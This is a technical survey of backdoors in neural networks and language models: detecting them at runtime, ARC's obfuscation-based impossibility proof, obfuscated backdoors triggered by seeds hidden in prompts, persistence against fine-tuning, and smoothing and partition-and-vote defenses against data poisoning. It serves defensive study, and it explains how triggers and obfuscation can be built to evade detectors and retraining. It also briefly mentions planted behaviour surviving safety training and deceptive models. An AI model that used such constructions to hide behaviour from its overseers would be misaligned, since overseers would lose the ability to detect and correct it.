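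Multiplying out the formula separates the two reasons. With 40 inputs, it becomes x₁x₂…x₃₉ ∨ x₄₀x₃₉. The part that computes x₁x₂…x₃₉ outputs 1 on only about one input in 550 billion, so a check for rare activity would catch the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might begin with a rewriting step like this. They don't give a general method, and multiplying out brackets can make a formula exponentially longer.

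A defender could also watch combinations of values from different places without changing the formula. In Read's example, only the trigger makes the output 1 while the last input is 0, so watching those two values would be enough. But the defender would have to know which pair to watch, and another backdoor might show up only in a combination of three or more values. If one layer of a language model computes 4,096 numbers, called activations, for an input, there are about 11 billion possible triples.

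### The normal reason for an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection faces the same difficulty in neural networks. The idea comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Its main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. Normally, the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, and its prediction is based on the diamond staying in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. ARC wants a method that can tell the two cases apart.

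ARC proposes to start with a set of trusted examples in which nobody has tampered with the cameras. The defender would look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the usual inputs, of why the model so consistently predicts a diamond on these examples, then test whether that explanation still accounts for the model's output on a new input. A detector that only looked for strange inputs would wrongly flag an unusual input that the model handles normally, and would miss an ordinary-looking input that triggers an unusual mechanism. ARC treats backdoors as one of the cleanest tests of such a method.

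In his talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC describes two weaknesses of looking for unusual activations without an explanation of the model's normal behaviour. The method gives equal weight to every direction in activation space, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that isn't a linear function of the activations, such as one that appears only in the product of three of them. With an explanation, the defender would know which combinations of activations to watch.

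Current tools are some way from providing this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the usual methods for breaking a network into parts find which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms produced them. This is like seeing that Read's formula gives 1 without knowing which of the two reasons made it 1.

ARC has not yet found a general method for producing such explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its plan as a bet that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that this is true, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

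Even with a good explanation, it might be unclear what counts as an anomaly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and an AI system that defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but the trusted examples contain nothing like this, so the detector would probably raise an alarm. The researcher fears that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set it off, while others at ARC expect false alarms only from stranger events. They also disagree about whether a deceptive model would be acting for an unusual reason.

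ARC's proposed remedy relies on incomplete tampering leaving inconsistent evidence. If the system tampers with two cameras and the defender removes half of its actions from the plan, the model may predict that one camera will show a diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half of an honest plan might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. The former researcher notes an exception that ARC has not resolved. If a robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI system is protecting them, removing half of the system's actions leaves some cameras exposed, so an honest plan looks like tampering.

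### Tests on language models and image classifiers

Researchers have also tested detectors that work without a full explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 similar to "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with names they had not seen.

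The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard measure of how far a case's activations lie from the trusted average scored 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the tasks. No detector worked for every model and task. The best detectors were perfect on addition for both models, but the best scored only about 0.75 on judging whether a text was positive or negative, although both models had learned the faulty rule.

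The detectors did about as well when the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer, so they weren't simply detecting wrong answers. But they may have been responding to the names in the prompts. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob", and adding more names made detection much worse on many tasks. Responding to an unfamiliar name doesn't show that a detector can recognize an unusual mechanism.

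*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't use activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model, favouring changes that preserve performance on trusted examples. For each copy, it measures the error on those examples and how far the copy's answer on the suspect input departs from the original model's. If the two rise and fall together across the copies, the answers probably depend on the same parts of the model. If they don't, the detector flags the input. ARC's averaging defence also uses functions close to the suspect function, but it only checks whether they give the same answer.

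A backdoor must leave ordinary answers intact, and the method relies on this. Keenan and colleagues argue that the backdoor will therefore depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect those answers, so disturbing the weights will affect triggered and ordinary inputs differently.

They tested this on language models with three kinds of backdoor. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, their detector scored at least 0.987, and detectors that read activations also did well once the model had fully learned the backdoor. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, their detector scored 0.98, and the best of the four activation-based detectors scored 0.76. On a model trained to make triggered activations resemble normal ones, the scores were 1.00 and 0.91. That training was designed to defeat detectors that read activations, so the result doesn't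 show how well their detector would work if an attacker targeted it.

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a scale on which 0.5 means that a defence achieves nothing and 1 means that it stops the backdoor without reducing accuracy. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, their best detector that judged images one at a time scored 0.93, and the best existing defence scored 0.83. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. They set each detector's alarm threshold to the value that gave the best result, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which images carried the trigger. One option they suggest for practical use is a threshold that flags 5 per cent of trusted examples, but this would give the bank far more false alarms than real ones if triggers were rare.

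Their detector also needs many more runs of the model than one that reads activations, so they propose using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that takes less compute. It separated pictures of house numbers from the everyday objects that one classifier had learned to recognise, although nobody had tampered with those pictures. The detector is therefore useful for noticing unfamiliar inputs, but it could raise the same kind of false alarm as the robot swarm.

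A third test returned to activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that prompts containing the trigger stood out in all eight backdoored language models tested. Their anomaly scores were 7 to 205 standard deviations above average, and the threshold for suspicion was 1.645. For one model, whose trigger was Harry Potter, the test scored groups of ten prompts, which is easier than judging a single input as it arrives. When the researchers added a penalty for high anomaly scores to the backdoor training, the model had difficulty learning the backdoor at all. This is encouraging for defense against attackers who rely on training, but an attacker who writes the model's program directly doesn't need the model to learn the backdoor.

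## Why does obfuscation defeat runtime detection?

In one of ARC's defendable classes, the defender wins by checking whether the suspect input is the one exception stated in the function's description. An attacker who writes the program directly could try to obfuscate it so that nobody can find the exception. Christiano and colleagues prove that if strong enough obfuscation exists, no efficient defender can win the runtime detection game for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can compute anything an efficient program can.

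### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is hard to understand. Ideally the new code would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running it. Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO.

An iO algorithm must be efficient, and the circuit it returns must agree with the original on every input. It must also be secure, meaning that if two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than negligible advantage.

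For example, "x AND (y OR z)" and "(x AND y) OR (x AND z)" agree on all eight possible inputs. The first has two gates and the second has three, so a programmer would add an idle gate to the first to make the sizes equal. After iO, no efficient algorithm can tell which version the programmer started with. Multiplying out the brackets in Thomas Read's formula exposed the trigger, but with iO a defender can't tell whether the programmer began with the nested formula or the multiplied-out one.

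With unlimited time, iO is easy. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a method that Barak and colleagues had noted. The obfuscator puts all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original. It therefore outputs the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of equal size. The number of circuits grows exponentially with their size, so the hard part is achieving iO efficiently.

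The security condition covers only circuits that agree on every input. A backdoored function always differs from the clean one on the trigger, and in ARC's game the defender has the trigger. The attacker therefore also needs a clean function whose output on the trigger the defender can't predict.

### Puncturable pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function provides such answers, because they look like coin tosses to anyone without the key K. If the function is puncturable, the owner of K can make a punctured key for any input x\*. The punctured key gives the same answers as K on every other input. K's answer on x\* still looks like a coin toss, even to someone who has the punctured key and knows x\*.

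A 1986 design by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali has this property. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random. The owner applies the generator to K and splits the result into two halves, labelled 0 and 1. Applying the generator to each half gives four strings, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. After n rounds, every n-bit input would have its own string, whose first bit is the function's output for that input. A program can compute a single output in n steps by following one path through this tree of strings.

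Suppose inputs have three bits and x\* is 101. The path to x\* goes through 1, 10 and 101. The punctured key consists of the strings just beside this path, at 0, 11 and 100. The string at 0 gives the answers to the four inputs that begin with 0, the string at 11 gives the answers to 110 and 111, and the string at 100 gives the answer to 100. This covers seven of the eight inputs. The string at 101 still looks random, because one half of the generator's output doesn't help predict the other half. With 128-bit inputs and 128-bit strings, the punctured key is only 2 kilobytes.

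One-way functions are enough to build a pseudorandom generator, so they are also enough for a puncturable pseudorandom function.

### ARC's proof

The attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely and picks a random key K. Let C_K be the circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with this key and outputs one bit. The clean function is f = iO(C_K).

When the referee names the trigger x\*, the attacker punctures K at x\* and writes a program with two rules:

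- On any input other than x\*, compute the answer with the punctured key.
- On x\*, output 1 − C_K(x\*), which the attacker works out in advance and writes into the program as a constant.

The backdoored function f\* is the obfuscated form of this program. The punctured key gives the original answers everywhere except on x\*, so f and f\* differ on exactly one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

To show that the defender can't win, ARC introduces a third function, f̃, which never appears in the game. It is the obfuscated form of the same program with the correct answer C_K(x\*) hard-coded for the trigger. The proof then moves from the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps.

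| Function and input | Program before obfuscation | Why it is indistinguishable from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| f with a random input x | Original key | |
| f with x\* | Original key | x\* is also a random input |
| f̃ with x\* | Punctured key, correct answer on x\* | iO |
| f\* with x\* | Punctured key, opposite answer on x\* | Puncturing |

The change from x to x\* needs no assumption. The referee draws both from the same distribution after the attacker has chosen f, so the two pairs have exactly the same distribution.

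The functions f and f̃ give the same answer on every input, including x\*, so iO makes them indistinguishable once the attacker has padded the programs to equal size, even to a defender who knows x\*.

The change from f̃ to f\* depends on puncturing. Suppose a detector could tell these two functions apart with advantage a. Someone who has the punctured key, x\* and a bit b could use the detector to guess whether b is the true answer on x\* or a coin toss. He would write b into the program as the answer on x\*, obfuscate the program and run the detector on it. If b is the true answer, he has built f̃. If b is a coin toss, he has built f̃ or f\* with equal probability. He would succeed with advantage a/2, which puncturing rules out unless a is negligible. The obfuscator has to be efficient here because he runs it himself.

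A detector's advantage over the whole chain is at most the sum of its advantages at the three steps. The sum is negligible, so an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

The proof also covers mechanistic defences, because following every gate of f\* as it processes the trigger is another efficient computation on the function and the input. Changing one bit of the trigger and running the function again can expose the signature backdoor, but it doesn't help here because the outputs on neighbouring inputs look random and unrelated.

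A defender with unlimited time would almost always detect the backdoor. If the circuits have descriptions of a billion bits, their VC dimension d is at most a billion. For n = 128, ARC's bound of 15dε then limits the probability of failure to about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. The defender could try every key until one matched the function's outputs on ordinary inputs.

A defender who had the original key K could tell whether the function she received was backdoored by computing C_K(x′) for the suspect input x′ and comparing it with f′(x′). The two values agree if the function is clean and differ if it is backdoored, so she would not need to read the obfuscated code. ARC suggests that access to the whole training process might help a developer in a similar way. The gap in the punctured key inside f\* points to x\*, so finding that key would also be enough, and the obfuscation has to hide both keys.

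### Backdoors in obfuscated neural networks

The attacker in ARC's proof can reverse only one answer, in a function that has no practical use. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues use iO to build a backdoor closer to Snoogle's, which works on any application and in a network trained for any task.

The construction assumes that even an honest company obfuscates its networks before releasing them. The company trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, applies iO and converts the result back into a network. Snoogle does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

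To build the backdoor, Snoogle chooses a secret 128-bit seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to turn it into a 256-bit string r. The circuit contains r but not the seed. It treats the leading bits of each number in an application as the real content and the trailing bits as a possible trigger. The backdoor activates if the trailing bits contain a seed that the generator turns into r and a valid signature on the leading bits. The network then outputs the value Snoogle chose.

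An application with 40 numbers and 16 trailing bits in each can hold 640 bits, enough for the seed and a 512-bit signature. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the first 16 bits of each stay fixed, the trigger changes each number by less than 0.00002.

The proof starts by replacing r with a truly random 256-bit string, which no efficient reader would notice if the generator is secure. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the probability that the random string is one of them is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If it isn't, the backdoor can never activate, and the circuit computes the same function as the honest one. Under iO, the obfuscated forms of these two circuits are indistinguishable, so no efficient reader of the weights can tell Snoogle's network from an honest one.

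The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable, and the signature also makes it non-replicable. This doesn't settle the question Goldwasser and colleagues left open about natural training methods, because such methods would not normally produce an obfuscated network.

This backdoor defeats certification but, unlike ARC's, doesn't defeat runtime detection. The one-bit change that can expose the signature backdoor can expose this one too. Kalavasis and colleagues also point out that adding noise to the input would disturb the trailing bits, though they expect attackers could find ways around such defences.

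For language models, the paper combines an honest model and a malicious one in a single program, and a seed hidden in the prompt switches from the first to the second. Text has no trailing bits to hide the seed in, so the paper assumes that some method exists for hiding a string of bits in a prompt and recovering it. It doesn't construct one, but suggests as an illustration that a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled, which a reader might well notice. This version has no signature, and the paper leaves non-replicability for language models to future work.

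Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this scheme are contrived, because they must contain obfuscated circuits. A bank that had ordered an ordinary network could refuse an obfuscated one. Another oddity is that the honest company must pad its circuit to the size of the backdoored one, because the definition of iO covers only circuits of equal size. An honest language model would therefore need enough padding to match a program that contains two models.

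Kalavasis and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies have good reasons to obfuscate. A network's weights can reveal how it works and leak its training data. Companies already sell software such as Microsoft Office as machine code, without the readable source, so buyers would plausibly accept an unreadable model too. But obfuscating a model isn't yet practical.

### How far iO is from practice

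For years, every proposed construction of iO relied on assumptions that its inventors had made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based entirely on problems that people had studied for other reasons. It needs four assumptions:

- **SXDH:** in certain pairs of groups, no efficient algorithm can tell g^(xy) from a random element when given g^x and g^y.
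- **Learning with errors:** linear equations with a small random error in each look random to anyone who doesn't know the solution.
- **Learning parity with noise:** the same is true when most of the equations are exact and a few have large random errors.
- **Local generators:** some pseudorandom generator computes each output bit from a fixed number of input bits, and still produces substantially more bits than it receives.

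Each assumption must hold even against attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. This is a much stronger foundation than iO had before, but it requires more than the one-way functions behind the black-box backdoor or the lattice problems behind the Fourier one. Cryptographers use elliptic curves for the groups in SXDH, so a large quantum computer could break that assumption with Shor's algorithm. Other researchers are working on versions of iO that would resist quantum computers.

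iO is still too inefficient to be practical. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, designed circuits for a signature scheme whose security depends on iO, but left the obfuscation out. They report that with the best quantum-resistant method, the size of the obfuscated circuit grows only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the original, but that even this overhead is too much for their scheme.

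Running an obfuscated program is also slow. A major reason, according to *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), is that recent schemes must rerun an encryption algorithm for every bit of the input. The paper proposes using simple matrix products instead. PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of a related project at the Ethereum Foundation, sets a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits and lists the work as 10 per cent complete. For comparison, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million bits.

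So the bank has no reason to expect an iO backdoor in its classifier today. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and ask whether weaker cryptographic tools would be enough. The 2026 backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues relies on lattice problems instead of iO, but gives its owner much less control over the model.

### What the theorem means for an ordinary network

ARC's theorem rules out any efficient detection strategy that works for every polynomial-size circuit. The same limit applies to polynomial-size neural networks, because they can simulate circuits gate by gate. Finding such a strategy would refute at least one of the four assumptions of Jain and colleagues. iO is slow, but the theorem still applies because it only requires the obfuscator to run in polynomial time, however large the polynomial.

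The theorem shows only that every efficient detection strategy fails on some circuits, not that backdoors in a typical network are hard to detect. The attacker in the proof chooses both the clean function and its backdoored version. The clean function is already obfuscated, and it approves about half of all applications in a pattern that no efficient algorithm can predict, so no bank would want to use it. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction.

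Obfuscation can't stop a defender from relearning the clean function, because this doesn't require reading the model's code. The defender only has to predict the clean function, so it doesn't matter how complicated the backdoored one is. If the bank knows that an honest classifier would belong to some efficiently learnable class, it can detect triggers even in a perfectly obfuscated model, provided that ε is small enough and the trigger is random. Relearning fails in the proof of ARC's theorem only because nobody can efficiently learn a pseudorandom function, and a useful classifier is more predictable than that.

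Real networks fall between these two cases. Their developers trained them on examples, so retraining should reproduce most of their answers, but perhaps not all. If most retrained copies disagreed with an honest classifier on 3 per cent of ordinary applications, the bank would raise a false alarm on each of those applications. It would also miss a trigger on any application where the retrained copies made the same mistake that the attacker had planted. Neither the theorem about circuits nor the one about learnable classes determines how well an efficient defender could do on the applications where retraining fails.

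## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A bank that can't find a backdoor might still be able to break it. The simplest way to try is to train Snoogle's classifier a little further on the bank's own loan records. Gradient descent would adjust the weights slightly, which might disrupt a delicate backdoor for much less than the cost of training a new classifier.

The signature backdoor would usually survive this training. Training changes a weight only if a small change to it would alter the loss on the training examples. The bank's records contain no valid signatures, so the signature checker outputs "no" on all of them. Suppose its last step is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if its weighted input reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. Small changes to the checker's weights then don't change its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training doesn't change them.

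In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved something much more general. An attacker can rewrite any network N as a network N′ that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. However long the bank runs gradient descent on N′, no weight moves. N′ consists of three copies of N side by side, plus one final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. It outputs 1 if

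v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. Changing one weight in the final unit makes no difference either, because the three outputs are always all 0 or all 1, and any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, every component of the gradient is zero.

This network is contrived. The output of a threshold unit is flat except where it jumps, so a network of such units has a zero gradient at almost every setting of its weights, even without the copies. For this reason, developers train networks of smoother units. The bank would notice that training had changed nothing, and anyone who read the weights would see three identical copies. The bank could keep one copy and replace the threshold units with smooth ones, or add noise to all the weights at once,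 which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also leaves out weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights.

The theorem implies that further training can't be guaranteed to remove every backdoor, but it doesn't show that further training usually fails. Experiments are better evidence of whether it does, and in some of them, behaviour planted in language models survived safety training.

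Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make the Fourier backdoor persistent. Its key works with any weights in the last layer, so retraining only that layer would not help the bank, but retraining the first layer might. In the earlier example, where the key had length 20, random changes of about 0.025 to each first-layer weight would shift the weights' inner products with the key by about half a unit, and the cosines would no longer all change sign together. These changes are small compared with the weights' standard deviation of 1, but real training doesn't move weights at random.

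### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

The bank could instead leave the model alone and change how it uses it. For each application x, it could run the model h on many copies of x with random noise added, and average the outputs. If the noise t has a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t).

Suppose the model outputs a score between −1 and 1. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any two inputs x and x′,

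|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) × (distance between x and x′).

This holds for any h, even a malicious one, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have nearly the same distribution. The bank can't compute the average exactly, but it can estimate it to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence from about 1,060 noisy copies, however many numbers an application contains.

Smoothing also blurs the model's legitimate answers. To bound the added error, the proof assumes that ordinary inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance. With d input numbers, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. The bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own records, so it needs these assumptions only to predict it before testing.

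Smoothing works well against very small triggers. In the obfuscated network with 40 input numbers, the trigger changed each number by less than 0.00002. Noise with σ = 0.002 would limit the trigger's effect on the score to 0.25. If L is 1, the noise would add at most about 0.025 to the average error.

Suppose an application has 10,000 numbers, L is only 0.001, and the trigger changes 513 of the numbers by one unit each, enough for a 512-bit signature and the desired answer. The distance is then about 22.6. To limit the trigger's effect to 0.25, the bank would need a σ of about 350. The bound on the added error would be about 70. Errors on this scale can't exceed 2, so the guarantee would be worthless.

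If Snoogle knows how much noise the bank will add, it can choose a trigger that moves the input much further than the noise does, and use error-correcting codes so that the backdoor still works on the noisy copies. The bank then averages many answers that Snoogle controls. More noise would defeat this trigger, but it might also ruin the model on ordinary applications.

A backdoor for a secret list of favoured taxpayers is even harder to remove by smoothing, because their filings need no alteration. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input around a chosen one. This hardly affects accuracy, because small neighbourhoods take up almost none of a high-dimensional space. In 10,000 dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of its volume. The smoothed model would still give similar answers to similar filings, but its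 answers to filings close to the favoured taxpayer's would all be wrong.

### Asking about random inputs

In the 2024 paper's solution, the bank queries the model on inputs that are not close to the suspect application and that each look like an ordinary random application. It then uses the answers to work out what the answer to the suspect application should be. Snoogle can't corrupt the answers to many ordinary inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, so the answers the bank gets are probably uncorrupted. The idea comes from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors.

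The simplest case is a function that is linear in modular arithmetic, such as a parity function on strings of bits. Let x + r stand for adding two strings bit by bit, where 1 + 1 = 0. A linear function satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and therefore

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To find f(x), the bank picks a random string r, queries the suspect model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Whatever x is, each query on its own is a uniformly random string. If Snoogle has corrupted 1 per cent of the model's values, each query has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a corrupted value, so the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. The bank repeats this 11 times with fresh random strings and takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least six of the 11 results are wrong, and the probability of that is at most about 3 in 100 million.

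This works for every x, including one that Snoogle chose as a trigger, whereas relearning works only if the trigger is random. The paper calls the defence oblivious because the bank never finds out whether the model had a backdoor.

To define security in general, Goldwasser and colleagues have the defender fix a "canonical" distribution of clean models, G, which may depend on the real-world data but not on the suspect model. One example is the distribution of models that the bank would get by training honestly. A global mitigator M, which produces a whole model, is secure if, for every suspect model f̃ whose error is at most some limit ε₀,

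TV(M(f̃), G) ≤ a negligible amount,

where TV is the total variation distance. M's output must also be accurate. Snoogle can choose any sufficiently accurate f̃, but its choice has almost no effect on what the bank ends up with.

The bank can check the suspect model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples. The method also requires the true answers to have a suitable structure, which the bank can't always check, so the method's security depends on that assumption. In this setting the attacker picks the trigger but not the distribution of inputs, the reverse of ARC's game.

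### Producing a whole clean model

The paper's global mitigator works for "Fourier-heavy" functions. These can be defined using a form whose yes-or-no answers are recorded as +1 or −1. For any set of questions, the parity function multiplies the answers to those questions. Every function of the form's answers can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parity functions. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight in its sum is at least τ in absolute value. For example, a decision tree of depth 10 is 1/512-heavy.

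Suppose every pattern of answers is equally likely and the true labels are close to some τ-heavy function. The bank proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list the parity functions with large weights.
2. It ignores the suspect model's weights and estimates the weight of each listed parity function from fresh labelled examples.
3. It adds up the weighted parity functions and uses the sign of the total as the answer.

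The suspect model can influence only the list. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in the heavy function. Weights that are at least τ in the heavy function are therefore at least 2τ/3 in the model, and those that are zero in the heavy function are at most τ/3 in the model. The algorithm can separate the two groups, so it returns the same list for any sufficiently accurate model Snoogle supplies.

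This can take far less computation than learning from random examples. For a form with 1,024 questions and a tree of depth 10, a standard learning method estimates a weight for every parity function of up to 10 questions, or about 3 × 10²³ weights, while the mitigator's list contains at most about a million. But the guarantee for this tree holds only if the suspect model is wrong on at most one form in 38 million. For a tree of depth 3, the limit is one in 2,304.

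### Correcting one answer at a time

Local mitigation returns only the answer for one input. Suppose Snoogle also sells the bank a model that estimates house prices from 100 measurements, and that true prices are close to a linear function of them. The modular trick fails here. The measurements have limits, so x + r could describe an impossible house. Even when the house is possible, x + r isn't uniformly distributed, so Snoogle could corrupt the values that the bank was likely to need.

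Goldwasser and colleagues use two points on a line instead. To value a house x\*, the bank draws a random point x from the permitted region and extends a line from x\* through x to the region's edge. It then draws a second point x′ on this line, in such a way that x′ is also uniformly distributed when considered alone. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x\*, any linear function satisfies

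f(x\*) = (r f(x′) − r′ f(x)) / (r − r′).

The bank repeats this with many pairs, discards those that are too close together, and takes the median of the results. At least one pair in eight is far enough apart to use. If the model and the linear function are each badly off on at most 1 per cent of houses, at most 32 per cent of the usable pairs give bad results, which is too few to spoil the median.

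For x′ to be uniformly random in the ball, it must nearly always be near the far end of the line, because in 100 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Its probability density along the line must therefore grow as the 99th power of its distance from x\*, rather than being uniform.

Both points are far from x\* and close to each other, so the bank has to extrapolate a long way, and small errors become large ones. If the points are 99.5 and 98.5 per cent of the way along the line, and the model's values are wrong by $5 in opposite directions, the estimate for x\* is wrong by $990. For 100 measurements, the theorem guarantees an estimate within $10,000 for every house if two conditions each hold for 99 per cent of houses: the model is within $5 of the true price, and the true price is within $5 of a linear formula.

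No housing market is that regular. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't grow with the number of measurements. But if a market were that regular, the bank could probably learn the formula directly from a few hundred sales.

The basic method also lets Snoogle decide where the estimate falls within the permitted $10,000. A second version prevents systematic bias if the true prices differ from the linear formula only by independent random noise. The bank compares the model's values with some real sales, estimates the bias that Snoogle has introduced, and subtracts it. It then splits its estimates into batches and averages the batches' medians. Snoogle can still make individual estimates vary, but can't raise or lower their average for a chosen house. Ignoring constants, this version magnifies errors by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n, where n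 is the number of measurements.

The same approach works for polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 points on the line instead of two. The errors grow much faster, by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ, which is about 700 million for 100 measurements and degree 3, again ignoring constants.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. The polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre of a ball of radius 1. In 10,000 dimensions, it is below 0.0001 on all but about 2 × 10⁻²² of the ball's volume. A suspect model that always outputs 0 closely approximates both this polynomial and the constant function 0, so a defender who can only query the model can't know whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

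### Where the structure runs out

All these methods need an equation that connects the answer on one input with the answers on other, random inputs. Without such structure, querying the suspect model gives little advantage. If the true answers came from independent coin tosses, each query would reveal one answer and nothing about the rest, just as a labelled example would. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that a mitigator that has to work for every distribution of inputs cannot use queries to beat learning from random examples by more than a constant factor.

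Nobody knows of a suitable equation for the tasks that large networks perform. No known formula gives the right label for a photograph from the labels of two random photographs, and most points on a line through two photographs are blends that no camera would produce. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, but the random points the defence needs would usually fall in other regions, where the network follows different linear formulas.

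Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether broader families of functions common in real data can be corrected in this way. They also suggest using the network's weights, which their methods do not use. A defender who knew the architecture might find relations between the network's outputs that queries alone would not reveal.

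## What can be guaranteed when the defender sees the training data?

Suppose the bank stops buying classifiers and trains its own on a million past loan records. It collects some of the records from outside brokers, and Snoogle has slipped in a few false ones. This attack is called data poisoning. The bank is in a stronger position than before because it controls the training and Snoogle wrote only a small part of the data. The bank can prove that the false records did not change a particular decision, even if it knows of no equation connecting the answers on different inputs.

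### Partition and vote

The method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The bank divides its records into 1,000 groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on every application. Each record belongs to only one group, so a false record can corrupt at most one model.

Suppose 600 models vote to approve an application and 400 vote to refuse it. At worst, a corrupted model switches its vote, which reduces the lead of 200 by two. Snoogle therefore has to corrupt 100 models just to produce a tie. In general, if the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂, the decision is safe against

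(n₁ − n₂)/2

inserted or deleted records, or one fewer if the runner-up would win a tie. This number is the decision's certificate. Altering an existing record counts twice, because it can remove the old version from one group and add the new version to another. The vote of 600 to 400 therefore withstands about 100 insertions but only about 50 alterations.

A record's group must depend only on that record. If the bank dealt out its records in order, one extra record near the top of the list would move all the later ones into different groups. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by the number of groups. They also sort each group and fix the random numbers used in training, so the same records always produce the same model. Snoogle may be able to choose which groups its records join, but the certificate holds even if each record corrupts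 a different model.

The theorem applies to any two training sets that differ by few enough records. The bank can therefore count the votes of models trained on the data it has, and conclude that models trained on the clean data would have reached the same decision. This also works for an application that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such certificates protect against backdoors as long as the trigger would not have worked without the poisoned data. The bank can use the certificate without knowing what the trigger looks like, but it needs an upper limit on the number of false records.

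### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it makes more mistakes than a model trained on all of it. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs. The last column below gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified.

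| Data | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
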